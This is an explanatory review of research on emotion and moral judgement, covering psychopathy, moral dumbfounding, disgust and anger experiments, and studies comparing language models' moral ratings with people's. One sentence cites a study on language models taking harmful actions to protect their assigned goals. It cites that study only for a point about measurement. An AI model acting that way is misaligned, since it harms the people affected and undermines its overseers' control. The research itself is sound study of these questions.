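Someone who can recognise a wrong may still commit it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports on 102 students who read ten moral dilemmas and said whether an act in each was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, more often said that they would sacrifice someone for a greater benefit, but they did not more often call it acceptable. Few of these students are likely to have been clinical psychopaths, and people may not do what they say they would. Still, the traits were related only to what students said they would do, which suggests that people consult something besides their moral judgement when they imagine acting.

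Levy's worry about the forced-choice study can also be tested by asking separately about people's own standards and society's. In an experiment in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some online participants judged whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others judged whether society would. If psychopathy only affected people's knowledge of society's standards, it should relate to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the forced-choice study, now describes psychopathy as a disorder of moral appreciation, a term that allows for someone knowing the rules without grasping their importance.

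*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* measured conduct more directly. In this study, 25 patients with ventromedial brain damage chose between resting and exerting themselves to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. They exerted less force for the other person than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere did. Nobody asked them to judge anything, so the experiment shows that they were less willing to exert themselves for others, but not whether they thought this was wrong. Patients with damage nearer the side of the region, however, were more helpful than patients with damage elsewhere.

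A lack of helpfulness or sympathy can have different causes. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, distinguish between patients who cannot tell accurately what others feel and patients who could but are not motivated to try. An unmotivated patient may correctly identify the emotion in a face when an experimenter asks, and so appear unimpaired. But the same patient may never look at an unhappy friend's face without being told to.

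## Experiments on emotion in people's moral judgements

Brain damage and psychopathy change more than a person's emotions, so studies of patients can't settle how far everyone else's moral judgements depend on emotion. Psychologists have therefore measured the emotions of healthy adults as they judge, and have tried to change those emotions to see whether the judgements change too. Such experiments can bear on four different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

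- Emotion accompanies moral judgement. Researchers only have to find that people who judge an act wrong also tend to feel something about it.
- Emotion causes moral judgement. The feeling about the act has to come before the judgement, and changing the feeling has to change the judgement even if people's beliefs about the act stay the same.
- Emotion biases moral judgement. A feeling with an unrelated source, such as a bad smell in the room, has to make people judge more harshly or more mildly.
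- Emotion is part of what a moral judgement is. Someone with no emotional response to an act, and no tendency to have one, has to be incapable of really judging it wrong.

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements come directly from feelings or consist of them. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that when we call an action vicious, we mean only that thinking about it gives us a certain feeling. Rationalists hold that people reach moral judgements mainly by reasoning from what they believe about the act, and that feelings play a smaller part.

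### Emotional reactions to moral events

Different events call for different emotions. If a driver who is texting hits a cyclist, a passer-by may feel anger at the driver and compassion for the cyclist, while the driver may feel guilt or shame. Guilt is usually about a particular act that hurt someone, and it makes people want to repair the harm. People who feel shame feel that the act has exposed them as bad or inferior, and they want to hide. People feel compassion for someone who is suffering, whether or not anyone did wrong.

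*Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013) reviews research on how people react emotionally to others' wrongdoing. Rozin and colleagues found that violations of someone's rights mainly evoke anger, violations of purity evoke disgust, and violations of a group's norms evoke contempt. Anger also responds more readily to reasons than disgust does. When people learn that someone broke a norm unknowingly, their anger falls but their disgust does not. Anger therefore changes with some of the same facts as blame, as we would expect if it often follows a judgement about the agent.

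The simplest way to measure these emotions is to ask people what they feel, but English speakers also use "disgusted" when they are angry. Mancini (2025) describes researchers as still divided over whether wrongdoing causes physical disgust or people only use the word figuratively. Royzman and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking about nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. Participants reported more of these symptoms after reading about sex between siblings than after reading about sex between unrelated people who had grown up together.

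Researchers can also record the electrical activity of facial muscles. Chapman and colleagues measured activity in the muscle that raises the upper lip, and found similar responses when people drank something unpleasant, looked at pictures of contaminants and received unfair offers in a money game. In a study by Cannon and colleagues, violations of purity and fairness activated muscles involved in expressions of disgust, while harmful acts activated those involved in anger. Stronger activity predicted harsher judgements. However, Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, mention the objection that people may make such faces deliberately to signal disapproval.

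A third measure is skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. It shows that someone is aroused, but not which emotion they feel or what it is about. A participant who agrees to push a man off a bridge might sweat at the thought of his death or from worry about what the experimenter will think.

All these measures support the claim that emotion accompanies moral judgement, but none shows which comes first. Response times might help answer that question. According to Malle, people can say that an act is bad faster than they can report a feeling or a specific emotion. If they judged the act by noticing how they felt, the feeling should have been available first. But reporting a feeling may take longer because people have to look inward and find a word for it. The finding counts against the idea that people consult a conscious emotion before they judge, but they may still have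 an emotional response they haven't yet noticed.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement it appears to support. His social intuitionist model describes how people reach moral judgements and influence one another's:

1. An event triggers an intuition, which is a quick, automatic evaluation, and a moral judgement follows without effort.
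2. The person then looks for reasons, usually to defend the judgement already made.
3. When people share their reasons, they may trigger new intuitions in others. Simply learning that friends condemn something can have the same effect.
4. Less often, someone reasons their way to a judgement that overrides the first intuition, or sees the case from another person's side and has a new intuition about it.

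For example, a woman who hears that a colleague has padded his expenses may condemn him at once and look for an argument only when someone defends him. In the model, reasoning can change minds, but mostly in conversation.

An intuition need not be an emotion. Haidt writes that people who think about incest feel "a quick flash of revulsion", but people might apply a rule just as quickly and automatically, as they do in Mikhail's theory. So evidence that a judgement came before its reasons is not yet evidence that a feeling produced it.

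Malle also asks what kind of judgement an intuition is supposed to be. If it is only a fast evaluation of an event as bad, it leaves out much of what people consider when they judge an act wrong. If it is a full judgement of wrongness, it already includes much of the processing that Haidt wanted intuitions to replace.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence concerns a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, travelling in France during a college vacation. They decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

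In 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 31 students about stories of this kind. When a student disapproved of what Julie and Mark had done, the interviewer argued that it had harmed nobody and that being disgusting did not make it wrong. The share of students who said it was OK rose from 20 per cent at first to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others dropped their reasons but kept their verdict, saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, defined as stubbornly maintaining a judgement, in a puzzled way, without supporting reasons. Stanley (2019) notes that other taboo violations, such as eating a pet dog, can have a similar effect.

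If the students had reached their verdict by reasoning about harm, they should have changed it when they lost that reason. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had lost that reason. They thought many people do not believe a story in which incest has no bad effects, and stop mentioning harm only because the interviewer has ruled it out.

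They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings kept the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship didn't suffer and 20 for the claim that there were no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

They then interviewed 28 students much as Haidt and colleagues had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the argument that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, most withdrew at least one reason, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, they looked dumbfounded. But when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. Most of those whose answers conflicted explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought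 they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the act, said whether they believed it was harmless, and said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. Only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable, and four of them had still said that the act was not OK. When interviewers pointed out the conflict, one student changed her verdict, another decided that harmless violations could be wrong after all, and a third explained that he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

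In the same study, students who felt more disgust disapproved more often, but disgust no longer predicted disapproval once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive unharmed. Landy and Goodwin describe a related experiment that used a scenario in which someone had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Participants' judgements depended more on which choice they thought would cause less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy.

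The estimate of one in 53 rests on a strict test, which counts anyone who accepts a reason as having one. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) objects that someone can accept a reason that had nothing to do with their judgement. In its experiments, the researchers excluded participants only if they had both stated a reason themselves and endorsed it, and they again found evidence of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues also concede that people may infer harm because they have already judged an act wrong. But Malle reports that Stanley and colleagues made people judge such acts more harshly by drawing attention to the harm they could cause, so beliefs about harm are probably not just excuses.

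Haidt and colleagues never published their interviews in a peer-reviewed journal, and nobody had directly replicated them before *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). In its last two experiments, McHugh, McGann and colleagues found that 20 and 16 per cent of participants admitted having no reasons for their judgement. Including people who only declared that the act was wrong raised the figures to 32 and 24 per cent. McHugh (2023) also reports dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a sample mostly from North Africa and the Middle East, so it is not limited to American students.

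The frequency of dumbfounding depends partly on what counts as a reason. Haidt and McHugh treat "because it's incest" as an unsupported declaration. Malle thinks it justifies calling an act wrong, because it names the norm that the act violated. He considers it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to justify the norm itself with a philosophical principle. By contrast, people readily give grounds for blame. Uhlmann and Zhu similarly found that participants were less often at a loss to justify a judgement of someone's character than a judgement of a harmless but offensive act.

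Some people keep a moral judgement that they can't defend to an interviewer's satisfaction, but this doesn't show that emotion produced the judgement. A person who learned as a child that siblings must not have sex could also be unable to explain the rule, just as many fluent speakers can't explain the grammatical rules they follow.

### Feeling against calculation

Greene and colleagues proposed in 2001 that two processes compete when people judge moral dilemmas. One is fast and emotional and makes people reject certain harms outright, while the other is slower and more controlled and weighs consequences. On this dual-process account, the push in the footbridge case provokes an emotional response strong enough to make people reject it despite the lives it would save, while throwing the switch provokes a weaker response.

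Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion, including the medial frontal gyrus and the posterior cingulate gyrus, were especially active for dilemmas like the footbridge case. Avramova and Inbar add that people with more activity in these areas were less likely to endorse the sacrifice.

These areas do other things besides processing emotion, so activity there doesn't prove that participants felt anything, or that a feeling came before the verdict. Greene and colleagues had also found that people who approved of a harm like the push took longer to answer than people who rejected it, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. But McGuire and colleagues showed in 2009 that this difference depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everybody quickly rejected an obviously bad act.

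Changing people's mood gives more direct evidence, but the results are inconsistent. People who had just watched a funny video were more willing to push the man. This fits the theory if amusement counteracts the unpleasant feeling that normally holds people back. Elevation, the uplifting feeling people get from witnessing great virtue, is also pleasant, but it made people less willing to push him. Avramova and Inbar conclude that removing negative feeling is not enough to make people favour the greater good.

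Malle also reports the criticism that the theory wrongly matches each kind of verdict with one kind of process. One person might refuse to push the man after thinking carefully about his rights, and another might immediately choose to push him because it would save five lives at the loss of one.

### Making people feel disgusted

Experimenters often test whether emotion changes moral judgement by inducing a feeling unrelated to the case being judged. Landy and Goodwin explain that disgust suits this purpose because it can arise without anyone being at fault, as it does with rotten food. Anger, by contrast, normally involves the thought that someone has done wrong, so an angry participant already has something moral in mind.

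In 2005, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read one harmless word, either "take" or "often". Participants then read short descriptions of wrongdoing, half of which contained the word. They rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared.

In 2008, Schnall and colleagues tested how disgust affects moral judgement. Some participants made moral judgements in a room that smelled of a novelty "fart spray". Others sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man searches through a revolting toilet. Participants exposed to the smell condemned wrongdoing more severely than a comparison group did. In the other three experiments, this was true only of people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

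Other researchers failed to find that disgust makes moral judgements harsher, so Landy and Goodwin combined the results of 50 published and unpublished studies. They expressed the effect as d, where 0.2 counts as small and a positive value means that disgusted people judged more harshly.

| Studies | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
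| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

Small studies give imprecise results, which should scatter evenly above and below the true effect. Among the published studies, too many of the imprecise ones had large positive effects, which suggests that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The correction estimated that ten studies were missing, added them as mirror images of the most extreme positive results, and recalculated the average. These ten studies are a statistical guess, but the real unpublished studies had an average effect near zero, which also suggests that disappointing results were less likely to be published.

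Even the uncorrected effect of 0.11 explains only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. By the usual formula, an experiment with two groups would need about 2,600 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, far more than a typical experiment on the subject has.

Landy and Goodwin think the true effect may be even smaller, because the experiments often gave people something to disapprove of. The man in *Trainspotting* is a drug addict looking for his drugs, and someone who has to work at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter. Some of the extra harshness could come from that disapproval rather than from disgust.

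A defender of the effect can reply that an obvious source of disgust should have little influence, because people correct for a feeling when they know where it comes from. Schnall and colleagues gave this explanation when they found no effect in people who had put their arms into a disgusting goo. But among experiments that used a smell or taste, the largest effect came from one in which participants drank a bitter liquid, and they almost certainly knew the source of their disgust.

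Smells and tastes had larger effects on average than pictures, and imagining something disgusting had almost none. But larger replications have not supported the original findings. Schnall, Benton and Harvey had reported that washing one's hands after a disgusting film made moral judgements milder. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the experiment with enough participants to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting the original effect, and did not find it. In 2020, Ghelfi and colleagues published eleven replications of the bitter drink experiment, with 1,137 participants in total, and found no clear effect either.

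Some sentimentalists make the stronger claim that disgust can lead people to judge a morally neutral act wrong. Across 13 studies of neutral acts, Landy and Goodwin found an effect size of 0.21. They regard this as preliminary, because there were few studies and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. This is much stronger evidence of an association than the experiments provide, but it is weak evidence that disgust causes the harshness. Someone who cares a lot about rules may notice other people's body odour or dog mess more often, and so be disgusted more often. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts harsh moral judgement, and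 that easily disgusted people are more extreme in non-moral judgements too.

### Anger at someone else's crime

Anger seems to affect judgements of blame and punishment more than disgust does, though only in some circumstances. Avramova and Inbar describe an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which participants watched a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Some learned beforehand that he had been caught and punished, some that he had escaped, and others nothing about his fate. All the participants then judged four unrelated people whose carelessness had harmed someone.

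Participants who believed that the attacker had escaped recommended harsher punishments for the careless strangers, and the angrier they were about the attack, the harsher the punishments. Among those who believed he had been punished, anger made no difference. This is a clear example of bias, because the attacker's escape doesn't make a stranger's negligence any worse. But the bias depended on a belief about justice as well as on anger. Participants may have been left not just in a bad mood but with an unsatisfied wish to see somebody punished.

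In 1998, Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock found that anger about one event carried over to unrelated cases and made participants more punitive, but less so when they expected to have to justify their judgements. This effect of accountability fits the idea that communities keep blame in check by demanding grounds for it. It also suggests that people who judge anonymously may be more easily swayed by leftover anger.

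The effect is close to what Alicke's theory of culpable control predicts, since people who are already angry seem to look for someone to blame. However, it is only a bias. Nobody in these experiments condemned a blameless person out of anger alone, and the strangers whom participants judged had all harmed someone through carelessness.

### Is emotion part of the judgement itself?

The experiments are strong evidence that emotion accompanies moral judgement. They also show that unrelated anger can bias judgements of punishment, but the evidence that unrelated disgust biases moral judgement has mostly proved unreliable. It is less clear whether emotion normally causes moral judgement. People who feel more strongly judge more harshly, but their beliefs about harm often predict their judgements better, and the feelings may result from the judgements.

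Sentimentalists can reply that a bad smell isn't a fair test of their theory, because they think disapproving of cruelty means having a feeling about cruelty, not just feeling worse than usual while thinking about it. Someone who is fond of her brother doesn't become fonder of him because the room is pleasantly warm. Landy and Goodwin accept part of this reply, acknowledging that participants may have had unmeasured reactions to the wrongdoing itself, such as anger, that influenced their judgements far more than the induced disgust did.

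Some sentimentalists identify a moral judgement with a lasting disposition to feel, rather than with a feeling at a particular moment. A tired judge may feel nothing when she sentences a burglar, but she would still be indignant if someone burgled her neighbour, and would feel guilty if she stole something herself. This version can explain why, as Malle and Scheutz point out, people sometimes make moral judgements without much emotion. Experiments that briefly induce a mood such as disgust can't refute it, because they would leave the disposition unchanged.

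But this reply also prevents sentimentalists from relying on the experiments with hypnosis and foul smells, which they had cited as some of their best evidence. If changing a person's passing mood cannot test the theory, it cannot confirm it either. To test the disposition version, researchers would need to find people who lack the disposition altogether and see whether they can still judge acts wrong. Psychopathic offenders come closest, but the evidence about them is mixed, and a sentimentalist could use Levy's objection to the forced-choice study to explain away any correct answers.

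## Comparing the judgements of AI systems with those of people

The simplest way to assess an AI system's moral judgement is to give it vignettes that people have already judged and compare its answers with theirs. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and found that evaluations mainly test whether a model matches human judgements on carefully chosen scenarios. Such a match is stronger evidence of moral performance than of moral competence.

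Researchers first have to decide what counts as a model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so a researcher can either sample many answers and count them or read the probability of each answer option directly. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier work with both methods. In one of the studies it cites, the probabilities revealed judgements that models did not reliably state when asked in words. Researchers who use different methods can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's judgements.

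### Turing tests and Delphi

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test. In the original test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The moral version limits the conversation to morality, so nobody has to decide in advance which moral answers are correct. But the interrogator could recognise a machine because it answers better than people do. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore also described a comparative version, in which the interrogator says which of the two is less moral.

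At the time, no machine could come close to passing. Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that many people long thought a machine would need a moral theory written into its code, or some equivalent of the way people learn morality. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues instead trained a language model called Delphi on a large collection of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Users could describe an act and get a short verdict.

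Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, applied the comparative version of the test to GPT-4. They asked 299 American adults to rate the quality of moral evaluations without telling them who or what wrote each one. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than people's on almost every dimension, but then identified which ones came from a computer at a rate better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version and failed the original one, possibly because its evaluations seemed too good to have been written by a person.

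A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from university undergraduates, and attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. *A moral Turing test*, a later study with versions of GPT-3.5, also looked at how the text was written, testing whether signs of formal reasoning and talk of costs and benefits helped people detect the machine. A fluent justification can make an ordinary verdict look wise, so these tests tell us more about how people react to moral prose than about the judgements in it. Numerical ratings avoid this problem because they contain no prose that could sway the reader.

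### Why a high correlation can hide disagreement

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with those of people and found a correlation of 0.95. Schröder and colleagues call this striking in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), but reject the idea that such models can stand in for human participants. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues published a more detailed comparison in 2025. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they asked text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and the newer GPT-4o to predict how people would judge 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. They then compared the predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlation was again high, but the predictions clearly differed from people's average ratings in 52 of the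 60 situations.

Both results can be true because of how the correlation coefficient, r, works. If xᵢ is people's average rating of act i and yᵢ is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages across all the acts, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation between two sets of ratings is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line, and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. For example, people and a model might rate how wrong five acts are, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong).

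| Act | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a colleague's pen | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Jumping a queue | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Breaking a promise to help a friend move house | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Reading a partner's messages | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Keeping a lost wallet | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average** | **3** | **7.8** | **4.8** |

1. People's ratings differ from their own average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.
2. The model's ratings differ from its own average by −2.8, −0.8, 0.2, 1.2 and 2.2.
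3. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the products gives 5.6 + 0.8 + 0 + 1.2 + 4.4 = 12.
4. The squared differences add up to 10 for people and 14.8 for the model.
5. So r = 12 / √(10 × 14.8) ≈ 0.99.

The model ranks the acts exactly as people do, and its ratings correlate almost perfectly with theirs, but it is nearly five points too harsh on average. If a company disciplined staff for any act rated 5 or more, it would discipline only the wallet thief using people's ratings, but also whoever took the pen using the model's. The correlation doesn't measure this harshness because step 2 removes it by subtracting the model's own average.

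Correlation also hides exaggeration, because it divides by the spread of the ratings. This matters more for Grizzard's results, where the two models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. On a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral), a model that turned every +2 into +4 and every −2 into −4 would have a correlation of 1 with people. If there were as many +2s as −2s, its average error would also be zero, because the errors would cancel out. Only a measure that ignores the direction of the errors, such as the average absolute or squared difference, would reveal the exaggeration.

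One of Grizzard's models used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the average human ratings had 57 distinct values. Averaging may explain part of this difference, since an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people considered very different.

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied with newer models and new data. They asked 727 people representative of the United States to rate 144 scenarios. Half came from the 2023 study. The other half were rewritten versions that changed details such as how much harm the agent caused or whether the agent acted intentionally. These versions were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

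The correlations ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. They were a little lower for the rewritten scenarios (0.89 to 0.95) than for the originals (0.97 to 0.98), so remembering familiar cases can't explain most of the agreement. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and the openly available Qwen-3-32B showed no significant tendency to rate scenarios higher or lower than people did.

This last result doesn't fully answer Grizzard, because a test for an overall tendency in one direction can miss exaggeration at both ends. The average squared errors, which are more informative, were 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, 1.00 for GPT-5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points on the nine-point scale. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen-3-32B came closer to people's actual ratings.

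Whether an error of one point is large depends on how much human averages vary by chance. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their participants in half, the average ratings of the two halves differed by 0.23 points. They rightly conclude that a small but statistically significant gap between a model and people need not matter in practice. Still, GPT-5's typical error is several times larger than the gap between the two halves, even allowing for the extra weight that squaring gives to large errors.

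An average also hides how much people disagree. Researchers have tried to capture this disagreement by asking a model the same question hundreds of times, but the answers usually vary too little. Dillion and colleagues got better results when they asked the model directly how widely people's ratings would vary, or what share of people would choose each rating. The models could also predict fairly well which scenarios people would disagree about, but they were poor at estimating their own errors.

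However, asking what share of people would condemn an act tests a model's knowledge of public opinion. Levy made the same complaint about the forced-choice study of psychopathic offenders. A model that predicts opinion accurately might be useful for piloting a survey even if its predictions did not affect its advice or actions.

Dillion and colleagues compared two models' estimates of public opinion with surveys on family and gender roles in 32 countries, which were released after the models' training had ended. The correlation with the countries' average answers was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States and least accurate for Japan. When Llama received the age, sex, religion and other details of individual respondents, the correlation between its guesses and their answers was only 0.28. Agreement with Americans about short stories of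 help and harm is therefore a poor guide to agreement with people in other countries or on other moral questions.

### Human experiments repeated on models

The correlation between a model's judgements and people's across many scenarios depends mostly on easy contrasts, such as the difference between rescuing a child and beating one. A model could achieve a high correlation while treating Jenny's failed attempt to burn her partner exactly like an accidental burn. To find out which facts affect a model's judgements, researchers can repeat experiments that change one fact at a time and check whether the model's answers change as people's do.

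In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight vignette studies from moral and legal psychology with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. The models' agreement with people varied between experiments, and GPT-4 agreed with people most. Even when a model's answers correlated highly with people's, they differed systematically. The models tended to exaggerate effects that exist in people, partly because the models' answers varied less than people's.

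Low variation in ratings can exaggerate an effect because the effect size d divides the difference in average ratings by their spread. If harm raises people's ratings of blame by half a point and the spread is one point, d is 0.5. If harm raises a model's ratings by the same half point but the spread is only a quarter of a point, d is 2, which is very large. Researchers who repeat human experiments on models should therefore report the raw difference as well as d.

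Variation among a model's answers also means something different from variation among people's answers. People differ in upbringing and temperament, while repeated answers from one model differ mainly because it chooses words partly at random. Researchers can adjust this randomness with a setting called temperature, which Almeida and colleagues raised above the default for GPT-4 to get a wider range of answers. They also describe earlier work in which a GPT-3 model answered subtle questions of moral philosophy almost as uniformly as people would answer an arithmetic question.

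AI systems can also exaggerate human preferences when choosing between options. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave ChatGPT and other models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Like people, the models generally preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often more uncompromising. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 favoured inaction over action more strongly than the 285 Americans they were compared with.

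People also tend to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, the chairman of a company approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the programme harms it, but did not help it intentionally if the programme helps it, although he cared equally little in both cases. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that models acquire the same asymmetry during the further training that turns a basic text predictor into an assistant. A model with this bias would tend to judge foreseen harm as intentional, and people usually receive more blame for intentional harm.

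*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) repeats Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock's experiment on leftover anger with reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers artificially pushed the models towards anger, then asked about blame and punishment for drunk driving, medical errors and similar negligence. With the intermediate steps switched on, anger tended to increase blame and punishment, as it does in people. With the steps switched off, the effect was weaker or absent in some models and reversed in others. Deliberation thus made the models more like biased people, although it might be expected to reduce an emotional bias.

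*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models whose moral judgements resemble people's may still attribute different motives to the agents they judge. Since blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons, a model that misjudges those reasons could agree with people on the standard vignettes but disagree with them in cases where motive matters more.

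Moral luck shows why matching people's judgements is not always the right goal. Kneer and Machery's participants judged the mother whose son drowned more harshly mainly when they could not compare her with the luckier mother. A model would reproduce what looks like hindsight bias if it matched the separate ratings, but not if it matched the comparative ones. An experimenter can easily give a model both versions, because nothing carries over from one conversation to a new one, but someone still has to decide which human answers to count as correct.

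Experiments on the moral/conventional distinction also raise the question of what a model's agreement with people shows. A model could rate a theft as worse than a rude remark without having a separate way of judging moral matters from conventional ones. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looks for this separation inside 14 openly available models instead of relying on their answers.

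### Trolley problems and extended reasoning

Trolley problems are well suited to testing models because researchers can generate hundreds of variants. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Each model had to choose which of two groups to save. The groups contained one to five individuals and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. The models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families, whose developers have all since released newer models.

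When the groups differed in size, Samway and colleagues scored each model from 0 (it always saved the smaller group) to 1 (it always saved the larger). The average was 0.79 when the models reasoned before deciding and 0.64 when they decided first and explained afterwards. Models trained specifically in reasoning saved the larger group even more often. For example, QwQ 32B scored 0.93, while the similar Qwen 2.5 32B, without that training, scored 0.77.

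The order also affected the reasons the models gave. When they reasoned before deciding, they gave consequentialist reasons, which concern outcomes such as the number of lives saved, about as often as deontological ones, which concern duties, rights or fairness. When they reasoned after deciding, they gave more consequentialist reasons. This looks a little like Haidt's claim that people find reasons for judgements they have already made. However, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into the two kinds, and some of the categories are debatable. For example, saving the vulnerable counted as deontological, although a consequentialist could also recommend it.

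These dilemmas resemble trolley problems, but the models' choices are not permissibility judgements. Picking the larger group doesn't show whether a model would judge picking the smaller one forbidden. If a model refused to choose, the researchers asked again, up to ten times in all, so it had little chance to register an objection to the choice itself. The dilemmas also omit the contrast that makes the classic cases interesting, between causing a death as a side effect and using one person's body to save another. Whichever way the car goes, the deaths are side effects. A score of 1 therefore doesn't show whether a model would approve or condemn pushing a man off the footbridge.

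Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, collected yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios, including the footbridge and switch cases, from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered in an "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode that allows more reasoning, so differences in training could not explain any difference between the modes.

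Madur measured how far the models agreed with one another. The percentage of matching verdicts would be misleading, because two judges who each approve of 90 per cent of cases at random will agree on 82 per cent of them by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. Thinking changed 1 per cent of the verdicts of Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent of GPT-5.5's, 8 per cent of DeepSeek's and 9 per cent of Qwen's. All five models changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for a verdict more often than the verdict itself.

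The high overall agreement depended on easy cases. In instant mode, the models were unanimous about 79 scenarios. On the other 21, mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, alpha was 0.08. With thinking, alpha on these 21 rose to 0.23, and the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur considers the increase tentative because it isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

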